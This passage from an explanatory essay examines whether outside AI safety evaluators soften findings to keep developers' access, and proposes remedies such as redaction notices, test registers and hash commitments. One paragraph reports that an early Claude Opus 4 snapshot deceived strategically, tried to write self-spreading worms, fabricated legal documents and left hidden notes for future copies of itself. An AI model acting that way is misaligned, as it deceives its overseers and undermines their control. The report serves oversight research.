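0.30 = (2/3)π + 1/6, so π = (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 0.20.

The standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 150) ÷ (2/3) ≈ 0.056,

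which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 31 per cent. If the same 150 people had answered a direct question honestly and 20 per cent had said yes, the interval would be about 14 to 26 per cent. The die therefore costs a lot of precision, and the survey would need almost three times as many respondents to make up for it.

The protection is also incomplete. In this example, someone who says yes has about a 56 per cent chance of having softened a finding, compared with 20 per cent for a respondent picked at random. A suspicious employer could learn something from individual answers, so the survey should keep employers from seeing them, as it would without the die.

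The method fails if people don't follow the die. An evaluator who has never softened a finding may refuse to say yes just because she rolled a 1. If 10 of the 25 people who roll a 1 say no, only 35 yes answers remain, and the estimate falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested indirect questioning methods where the truth was known. They paid American online workers to play dice games in which a false report could win $2, then asked whether the players had been honest. They asked some players directly and others through forced response or another indirect method. Among 6,152 participants, forced response did not reduce misreporting compared with asking directly. Another method, the crosswise model, caught more cheats but also led more honest players to give answers that implied they had cheated. AI evaluators would probably understand the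 instructions better than most people, and they have much more to lose by admitting the truth than an anonymous online worker does. Forced response might therefore work better with evaluators, but nobody seems to have tried it on them.

The profession may also be too small to supply enough respondents. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who write or edit reports for access-dependent evaluators, but a handful of organisations employ most of them, and the total is probably in the low hundreds. If half responded, as in the survey by McCrabb and colleagues, researchers would need to contact 300 people to get 150 answers. Even if those 150 respondents were the entire profession, which would remove the uncertainty from sampling, the noise from the die would still leave an interval of about 11 to 29 per cent.

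The survey would also count people rather than reports. Ten colleagues who worked on one softened report could all truthfully answer yes, while a single author who softened five reports would add only one yes. Comparing organisations would be harder still. If one evaluator had only 30 respondents and the same 30 per cent said yes, the interval would run from below zero to about 45 per cent, so the survey could not show whether anyone there had softened a finding.

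## Why is self-censorship so hard to prove?

Even if every evaluator answered a survey honestly, the answers would only show how many think they have softened a finding. To prove that an evaluator censored itself in a particular report, someone would have to compare that report with the one the same people would have written about the same model if they had not needed the developer's cooperation, and no such report exists.

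Self-censorship is hard to prove because an evaluator that censors itself may never write the harsher sentence, and its staff may not know what they would otherwise have written. Someone who has worked with a company for three years and expects to work with it again can only guess how she would describe its model if she had never met anyone there. Redaction is easier to prove, at least in principle, because the text existed before it was removed. When OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage from its gpt-oss post, both organisations knew what the passage said.

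A report by another evaluator, or an older one by the same evaluator, is only a rough substitute for the report the evaluator would have written without self-censorship, because it also differs in the model, the test or the authors.

### How much a mild report shows

Suppose a reader believes there is a 30 per cent chance that an evaluator softens its reports to protect its access, and the evaluator then publishes a mild report. Suppose also that a candid evaluator would publish a mild report 60 per cent of the time, because many models pose little danger in tests, and that an evaluator that softens its reports would publish one 90 per cent of the time.

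Among 100 evaluators like this one, 30 would soften, and 27 of those would publish a mild report. The other 70 would be candid, and 42 of them would publish a mild report too. The share of mild reports that come from evaluators that soften is therefore

27 ÷ (27 + 42) ≈ 0.39.

So the mild report should raise the reader's suspicion only from 30 to 39 per cent, because an evaluator that softens its findings is only one and a half times as likely as a candid one to write a mild report (90 ÷ 60). Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio.

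Because the ratio is so close to 1, readers' prior beliefs matter more than the report. Someone who started at 10 per cent would end at 14 and someone who started at 60 would end at 69, so reading METR's report would leave them slightly further apart.

A candid evaluator might also publish a run of mild reports, because it writes cautiously or mostly tests safe models. Later mild reports therefore add much less evidence of self-censorship than the first. Eight of them would raise the estimated probability of self-censorship from 30 to 92 per cent if each counted as separate evidence, but the actual increase is smaller.

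Evidence of self-censorship is strong only if a candid evaluator would rarely produce it. A draft harsher than the published text is not enough, because candid evaluators also revise their drafts. If such a draft could be found for half of the evaluators that soften their findings and a fifth of the candid ones, finding one would raise the probability of softening from 30 per cent to about 52 per cent.

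An email would be much better evidence if it showed the lead author telling colleagues to drop a finding she believed so that the developer would let them test its next model. Suppose such an email would surface for 10 per cent of the evaluators that soften their findings and for 0.1 per cent of the candid ones, for example because someone had made a bad joke. The ratio would then be 100, and the suspicion would rise to about 98 per cent. The ratio would also be high if two witnesses separately remembered the same instruction, or if a private report flatly contradicted the public one.

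Failing to find the email, however, proves little. On the same figures, it would lower the suspicion only from 30 to 28 per cent, because most evaluators that soften their findings would not leave such an email where anyone could find it.

### Choices that leave no draft

An evaluator can also avoid an awkward finding before it writes anything. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. An evaluator with time for only six of seven attack scenarios might leave out the one most likely to embarrass the developer. It would then truthfully record lack of time as the reason in its planning notes.

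An evaluator can nearly always attribute an omission to lack of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An evaluator in a hurry has to leave something out, and its staff may not know whether the developer's likely reaction affected their choice.

Legitimate reasons for secrecy can also hide self-censorship. If an evaluator describes an attack vaguely and explains that the details would help criminals, readers can't check that explanation without the details. The same is true when an evaluator withholds details to protect trade secrets. Even candid evaluators can't publish what they cut to show that the cut was harmless.

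If an evaluator warns the developer about a flaw in a meeting and nobody writes it down, even an investigator with access to every document may not be able to tell how strongly the evaluator worded the warning.

### How developers choose their evaluators

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide who tests their models, what the testers assess and what the public sees. This control can produce mild reports even if no evaluator softens one.

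Suppose six evaluators write bluntly by temperament, six write gently, and all twelve report exactly what they believe. A developer invites five of the gentle evaluators and one blunt one. Their reports will be milder on average than those of the six it did not invite, and an outsider could easily mistake the difference for self-censorship. An investigator who searched the invited evaluators' emails would find no evidence of it, because none of them had softened their findings.

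A developer that wants the public to believe a favourable verdict also has a reason to invite the evaluator with the toughest reputation. That evaluator might soften its report and still seem blunter than its rivals.

Readers mostly see reports from evaluators that accepted a developer's terms, because an evaluator that refuses them may publish nothing about the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

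An evaluator chosen by a developer may risk losing other business with that developer, as well as access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. The possible conflict is a reason to ask for safeguards, but it is not evidence that Accenture has softened any findings.

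The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit, Fathom, campaigns for independent verification of AI, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. So few organisations produce few reports, which makes patterns in wording hard to detect. In such a small field, potential witnesses also often know the people they would accuse. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy on the safety of technical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

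These ties can soften reports even where access is not at risk, since people are often reluctant to embarrass their friends. They also make speaking out riskier, because an accuser could lose friends as well as future employers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made such people more cautious, whatever the real reason for it.

Voluntary admissions, such as METR's footnotes, only partly make up for the lack of witnesses. Evaluators choose which pressures to disclose, and those most willing to disclose them may have the least to hide. A reader who judged evaluators by how many pressures they admitted would suspect METR most and those that admitted none least. If governments and customers did the same, evaluators would have a good reason to stop disclosing pressures.

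### Why a candid evaluator might write the same report

Evaluators can also lose credibility by being too gentle. If METR called a model low-risk and the model then caused a disaster that METR had foreseen, funders and governments would have little reason to trust METR again. The developer would lose too, because an endorsement is of little use if nobody believes the evaluator. Nobody has measured whether the fear of losing credibility is stronger than the fear of losing access.

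A mild report may also be right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. He also said it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test setting. An evaluator who believes both things will write calm, heavily qualified reports even without pressure from a developer. If candid evaluators wrote mild reports 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, a mild report would raise the suspicion in the earlier example only from 30 to about 33 per cent.

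A careful evaluator probably drops more weak accusations than a careless one, so treating each omission as a concession to the developer would penalise evaluators for having high standards.

Evaluators that depend on developers have also reported damaging findings. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally". Anthropic published that advice in its system card.

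This case refutes the claims that an evaluator under contract can't give a developer a harsh verdict and that developers never publish one. It doesn't show that Apollo is equally frank about smaller problems, or that other evaluators would have been as direct.

Publishing Apollo's harsh verdict may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because the verdict applied to a snapshot that no customer could use. Anthropic's own staff had already observed much of the same behaviour. The company attributed most of it to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had largely corrected before release. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, and relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on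 the market.

In the earlier example, a harsh report would lower the estimated probability that the evaluator softens its findings from 30 to about 10 per cent, because only 10 per cent of evaluators that soften would publish such a report, compared with 40 per cent of candid ones. But if the developer does not much mind a finding, an evaluator that softens has less reason to hide it. If 30 per cent of evaluators that soften would publish the harsh report, the probability would fall only to about 24 per cent. An equally harsh verdict on a finished model about to go on sale would be better evidence of candour.

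### Self-censorship at the IMF before the financial crisis

Investigators did document self-censorship at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of risks. Its staff resemble dependent evaluators because they have to criticise governments that are also the IMF's shareholders. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the Independent Evaluation Office, a watchdog that operates independently of IMF management, examined why the IMF had given so few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007.

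The investigators read internal and public documents and interviewed current and former managers and staff, so they could compare what the IMF published with what its people thought at the time. In 2006, for instance, the IMF concluded in its report on financial stability that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. Internal records showed that the IMF's managers, many members of its Executive Board and most of the staff who reviewed the text were not convinced.

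That doesn't establish a motive. The office found that comments from other departments usually arrived too late to change much. It also found that the staff's confidential briefings to the Board before the crisis were largely as optimistic as the IMF's public statements. This suggests that many of the staff believed what they published. But the Board represents the member governments, so staff could have censored themselves in those briefings too.

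The interviews provided more direct evidence. Several senior staff said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Many believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders, and one explained, "you're owned by these governments". In some large countries the authorities openly pressed staff to tone down critical messages, and one staff member described the final meetings as "negotiation sessions on language". Staff reported no overt pressure from the United States. The office concluded that self-censorship seemed to be a significant factor even without such pressure.

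IMF staff seemed more comfortable criticising smaller countries. One unit covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had similar weaknesses, but the IMF raised risks with Ireland that it did not discuss with the United Kingdom. A department that surveyed its own staff in 2009 got similar answers, and one respondent complained of "no courage to take on countries, especially G7".

People who missed a crisis have a reason to say afterwards that they saw it coming but could not speak. The office reduced this problem by checking accounts against other sources and discarding unusual claims it could not support. It still documented a general habit without identifying particular warnings that staff had deleted out of fear. Some warnings left no usable record. Officials told the office that staff sometimes gave sensitive messages privately and orally, and a few admitted they no longer remembered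 what the staff had said.

The office also considered self-censorship a lesser cause than groupthink, staff deference to the expertise of large countries' authorities, and poor methods of analysis, though it acknowledged that this ranking was subjective. Even with this much access, it could not calculate how much fear had softened the IMF's reports.

The IMF's management accepted most of the criticism, and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, broadly endorsed the office's recommendations (IMF press release, 2011). In their formal response, staff agreed with the main thrust of the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. They said the office had quoted selectively, and that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in Britain and the United States but misjudged their importance. They called speaking truth to power an "exceedingly difficult issue for any international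 agency". Their objection is plausible for many reports, but it does not explain why people inside the IMF said they were afraid to criticise.

The watchdog had earlier faced a similar accusation. In 2004 it published a report on the IMF's handling of Argentina's financial crisis. The first draft emphasised mistakes by the IMF's staff and management, while the final version highlighted the failures of Argentine policymakers, according to *Independence of IMF's evaluation arm questioned* (2006), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. Outside reviewers concluded that the office had "accommodated management and staff sensitivities" at the expense of its report's value. They had interviewed more than 170 people and surveyed 760 managers and staff, according to their report on the IMF's website. In the reviewers' judgement, then, the office softened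 its report despite a formal guarantee of independence, and the draft made the change visible.

### Powers that nobody holds over AI evaluators

The IMF's *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office*, an undated memo that replaced guidance from 2002, sets out the office's powers. Staff must accept interviews and hand over the documents the office requests, including emails and notes. They don't need to get their supervisors' permission or tell them about the request. The office promises not to identify its sources, and it can appeal to the Executive Board if staff refuse a request. These rules may be newer than the inquiry into the financial crisis.

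There are exceptions for legal advice, personnel files and some of the top managers' confidential communications. The office has also had trouble using its powers. Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluation at the IMF* (2017) reports that a dispute over access during the office's evaluation of the IMF's work in Europe led to a new agreement on sharing information.

No outside body seems to have comparable standing powers to read drafts and emails at METR, Apollo or Irregular, require their staff to give confidential interviews, or appeal to a higher authority if they refuse. A court could demand documents in a particular case, and public auditors may be able to examine a government institute, but neither routinely compares what evaluators believe with what they publish. METR could voluntarily open its files to an investigator, but it would need developers' agreement to show material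 that its contracts keep confidential.

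## What would make omissions verifiable?

An evaluator can help outsiders check for omissions without opening its files to them. It can announce that something is missing, let another organisation read the full text, or leave a dated record that it can't later change unnoticed. Governments and developers can also give the evaluator less reason to leave anything out. Most of these arrangements cover only what the evaluator has already written down.

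### A notice that something is missing

METR's redaction summary statement is probably the least burdensome arrangement. The developer can keep sensitive information confidential, and readers learn whether any undisclosed redaction mattered to METR's conclusions.

The notice would not show a finding that METR dropped without being asked. METR also needs terms that allow such a notice, which it did not have in its pilot at OpenAI.

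Redaction notices are most useful when they are unfavourable. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

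*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Readers can tell from this that METR's view rests partly on unpublished evidence, but not whether that evidence would be alarming or reassuring. According to thezvi, Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI from speeding up research further. METR could have told readers more while revealing little of what Anthropic wanted kept secret, with a sentence such as "Anthropic removed three findings, two of which increased our concern".

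### An outside reader of the full text

A developer can also ask someone outside the company to compare the complete text with the public version. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge four things in public:

- what kind of information the company had cut, and how much
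- whether its published reasons justified the cuts
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report

The cuts were small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that Anthropic had removed nothing else.

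METR considered two redactions material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute (a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. The other covered how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep both private but recommended that the company summarise them, and the public report then mentioned that METR had received this information. Readers can therefore tell that extending the conclusion of low risk from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 depends on hidden evidence.

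METR also disclosed that an earlier version of its review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version lists 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed some issues and that some in the final version were new. Without the earlier text, readers can't check whether METR dropped each issue for a good reason, but they know that it dropped some and can ask why.

METR (2026) used the same four criteria in March to review the Opus 4.6 report. A later review found that the public and private versions of a report differed in substance. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more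 likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below two. But by METR's account the company had left out a doubt it had written down, so someone who read only the public text would have thought the company more confident than it was. Revealing the omission required someone who had both texts and was free to discuss the difference. Counting hedges or comparing with another tester would not have revealed it.

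An outside reader is less useful if the sensitive evidence was never in the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic's report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research. A reader checking for redactions might therefore have concluded that the report was complete.

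METR's list of updates includes five reviews of developers' risk reports, and in every case the developer was Anthropic. In these reviews, METR checks what Anthropic wrote. To check whether METR itself omits findings, someone else would have to compare its private reports with its public ones, and nobody seems to do this regularly.

### A public register of tests

An evaluator could list its planned tests in a public register before running them. Each entry would give the date, the developer, the evaluator and the planned tests. The evaluator would later add what happened to each test, such as "published", "not run for lack of time" or "developer withdrew". It would then need to explain why any registered test was missing from the report.

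A register would show when a company had withdrawn from an evaluation, even if the report didn't mention it. Suppose METR had registered, before it began its Frontier Risk Report, that five companies had agreed to take part. A report on four companies would have shown that one had left, even if the register had given only the number. An entry for an unreleased model could use a code name until launch to avoid revealing the company's plans to its rivals.

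The register would miss any scenario that the evaluator avoided trouble by leaving out of its plan. It would also be of little use if the entries were vague, because an entry like "cyber tests" would fit a report whether or not it included the attack on the simulated network. Good evaluators also follow up surprises, so they would have to add entries as they worked.

Companies might also object, and a company that can't withdraw unnoticed may decide not to join. The public would lose that company's evidence but might at least learn that the company had refused. No AI evaluator seems to keep such a register. METR's list of updates includes only work it has already published.

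### A copy of the private report for a regulator

Medicine has had something like a register for decades, and a regulator that holds the full results. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trials it intends to rely on, and submit their results whether or not it publishes them. FDA reviewers then analyse the data themselves.

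In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used FDA reviews to measure what doctors had not been told. They listed 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for each trial.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
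|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51, of which 48, or 94 per cent, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that 38 of the 74 trials did, or 51 per cent. The drugs' advantage over a placebo also looked about a third larger on average in the journals than in the FDA's data. It appears that 22 of the unfavourable results were withheld and 11 were softened. Even with this comparison, Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

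An AI evaluator could file its private report with a regulator on the day the developer receives it. The regulator could then see every later cut and change of wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the public gets a summary or a redacted text, while company boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full report.

The public would benefit only if the regulator compared the texts or let others do so. Turner and colleagues could do their study because they could obtain the FDA's reviews, some through freedom-of-information requests. If a regulator kept every private report secret, it would know about omissions, but no one else could see them.

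The FDA can also require drug companies to hand over their trials, because they can't sell a drug without its approval. AI regulators mostly lack this power. UK AISI or CAISI could store reports, but where testing is voluntary, they need the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. AI findings are harder to compare too. A drug trial has a main outcome that its sponsor chose in advance, so Turner and colleagues could check whether the journal article reported that outcome. Many AI findings are descriptions of behaviour, and two readers may disagree about whether a rewritten description is weaker.

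The European Union has part of such a system. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Developers following the code give the EU AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model. They include in it any reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract that keeps an evaluator's private report confidential may therefore also keep it from the regulator.

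### Committing to the findings in advance

A cryptographic hash function offers a way to fix the list of findings on a given date without showing it to anyone. The function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string, or to work backwards from a string to an unknown text.

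Suppose the evaluator in the invented case has 40 findings, including "The agent completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs." The evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. Before the developer sees a draft, the evaluator writes each finding as a separate entry, m₁ to m₄₀.
2. It draws a long random value for each entry, r₁ to r₄₀, and hashes the two together: cᵢ = H(rᵢ, mᵢ).
3. It puts the 40 hashes in order and hashes the whole list: R = H(c₁, c₂, …, c₄₀).
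4. It publishes R and the number 40 in a dated place where it can't alter them, such as a public archive that someone else runs.
5. When the report is ready, it publishes 31 findings with their random values. For the other 9 it publishes only the hashes, each with a code for the reason it withheld the finding.

Anyone can now hash the 31 findings with their random values, put the results in order with the 9 other hashes, and hash the full list. If the final hash matches R, the 31 findings are word for word what the evaluator wrote on the earlier date, and exactly 9 are missing. If the evaluator had changed "6 of 10 runs" to "may be able to complete some attacks", the final hash would not match. The evaluator could still write a gentler summary, but the original sentence would appear alongside it.

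The random values keep readers from guessing the withheld findings. Without them, a reader could hash eleven sentences, from "The agent completed the attack in 0 of 10 runs" to "10 of 10", and see which one matched. With a long random value added to each finding, the reader would have to guess that value too.

The 9 codes might show that the evaluator withheld 4 findings because they describe hazardous methods, 3 because they contain trade secrets, 1 because the developer is still repairing the fault, and 1 because the developer objected for another reason. Readers would probably ask about the last one first. The evaluator could also commit separately to a severity rating for each finding and reveal all 40 ratings. Readers would then know, for instance, that it had rated one of the trade-secret findings "serious", without learning what the finding was.

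The codes could be false, but a trusted inspector could check them. The evaluator would show the inspector a withheld finding and its random value, and the hash would prove that this was the original text and not something written for the inspection. If 2 of the 9 codes were false and the inspector opened 3 findings at random, the chance of catching at least one false code would be

1 − (7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 0.58.

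Opening 5 would raise it to about 83 per cent. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which could take on such work. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

The method can't detect findings that nobody wrote down. An evaluator that avoids an awkward test, or decides in a conversation that an attack "didn't really count", has nothing to hash. An evaluator could also soften an entry before committing to it, especially if it had already discussed the result with the developer. Or it could pad the list with trivial findings, because withholding 9 of 40 findings looks more open than withholding 9 of 10. Committing to the full log of runs as well would help, since an inspector could then check whether the entries cover everything important in the log.

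The technique is well tested. Web browsers use a related one to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites. But AI evaluators do not seem to publish commitments of this kind, and some might need permission to do so. Although the hash reveals nothing about a finding, OpenAI's published contract terms treat anything an evaluator produces by using a non-public model as confidential, which could include the number 40.

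### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them. Many industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Normally the plant hires the auditor, so an auditor who reports illegal pollution risks losing the client.

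Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians also returned to a random selection of plants to repeat some of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

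Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they inspected then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

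The trial is unusually good evidence that dependence causes auditors to misreport, because researchers randomly chose which plants got which system, whereas companies in the credit rating studies chose their own agencies. The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

Central payment would change little for METR, which takes no money from developers for its evaluations. Random assignment might do more, because a developer couldn't punish a harsh evaluator by inviting a gentler one next time. But random assignment would be hard to arrange while only a few organisations can do the work and they specialise in different things. Brundage and colleagues recommend a milder remedy, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

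Back-checks are already possible if the first evaluator keeps good logs. A second evaluator that repeated the ten attacks might honestly get 3 successes instead of 6. If it instead rescored the first evaluator's ten logs, it should get 6 again, so a published figure of 3 would need explaining. Rescoring also costs far less than new runs. But the developer would usually have to let the second evaluator see the logs, and rescoring would miss any finding that was never logged.

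### A deadline after which the evaluator may publish

An evaluator that is willing to publish everything may still have to wait for a developer that never finishes its review. A contract can prevent this by giving the developer a fixed period to correct errors and request narrow redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. Security researchers have long set similar deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

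A publication deadline exposes findings that a developer would otherwise block or delay indefinitely, but it doesn't help when the evaluator would rather not publish a finding. It also needs an exception for attacks that remain dangerous, and a developer could abuse that exception by leaving a fault unfixed.

The EU code limits how long a developer's disclosure procedure can delay the findings of outside evaluators to whom the developer gives access after a model's release. The limit is 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when disclosing a finding would increase a serious risk. The rule doesn't cover evaluations before release, when evaluators depend most on developers.

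### What evaluators asked for and what developers offered

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, produced AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed that it had lost a day of testing. The standard's questions about working conditions help readers find tests that an evaluator cut short, but they don't require the evaluator to list its findings. A developer that refuses the conditions loses only the right to claim that the evaluation met the standard.

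In September 2026 evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, and more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

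In private negotiations, however, both companies seem to have sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the companies were seeking it as recently as October 5. One of the two said the parties had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep secrets from reaching rivals. Such a rule would also make evaluators more dependent on their single host and comparisons between companies rarer.

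Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

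Anthropic's reply partly confirms the report, since a right to approve a new firm's text is editorial control. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of its pilot with METR and Redwood Research, who could not independently disclose redactions when they published their summary that month. The two sides had agreed to the pilot earlier, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since then. METR did tell readers that OpenAI had redacted some findings, Hindustan Times reported.

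On October 15, Anthropic announced better terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

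A right to publicly challenge a redaction is more useful than a right to say only that one exists. If METR publicly disputed Anthropic's claim that an embarrassing failure rate was a trade secret, readers still wouldn't know the rate, but they would know that METR thought the reason for withholding it was poor. The right helps only if METR is willing to use it against a company whose offices it works in. The November study of Anthropic's research doesn't show whether METR would, because the work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

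Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Third, including METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

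SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Trying out a new partner before trusting it with more is reasonable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in a review that Anthropic has to approve. A mild result from the first tier therefore warrants more caution than the same result from the third, although nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened anything.

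*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends terms close to METR's for every embedded evaluator. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. If METR raised a concern in March and the developer ignored it, the concern would reappear in the June report, and readers could ask why if it was missing without explanation.

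### What the law requires

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual independent audit. *Embedded Assessments* quotes the audit's scope as "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer had followed its framework and commissioned the tests it promised, even if the tester had weakened a finding of "6 of 10 runs" in its report. Another limitation is that the developer hires the auditor.

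California passed SB 813 in September 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Its companion, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register of auditors would help an investigator survey the profession or find former staff, but the state would need to list the audits themselves to reveal a silent exit.

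To expose omissions, an audit law would have to do more than require an audit. It would have to make auditors publish their findings or file them with the state, and keep the notes and drafts behind them. It would also have to protect auditors who report unfavorable findings.

Connecticut comes closer to the arrangement in Gujarat. Its pilot programme, created in May 2026, lets the state choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards, so developers don't pick their examiners. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a proposed federal law, verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months.

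The EU code covers publication, records and retaliation. Developers that sign it agree to publish summaries of their risk reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, though they may remove sensitive commercial information. They must keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. These records would help an investigator establish what a developer knew, but they are the developer's records, not the evaluator's notes and drafts.

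The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation against outside evaluators who test released models and publish in good faith, which would rule out suing them or closing their accounts over their findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise supports legal protection for third-party evaluators, known as safe harbours.

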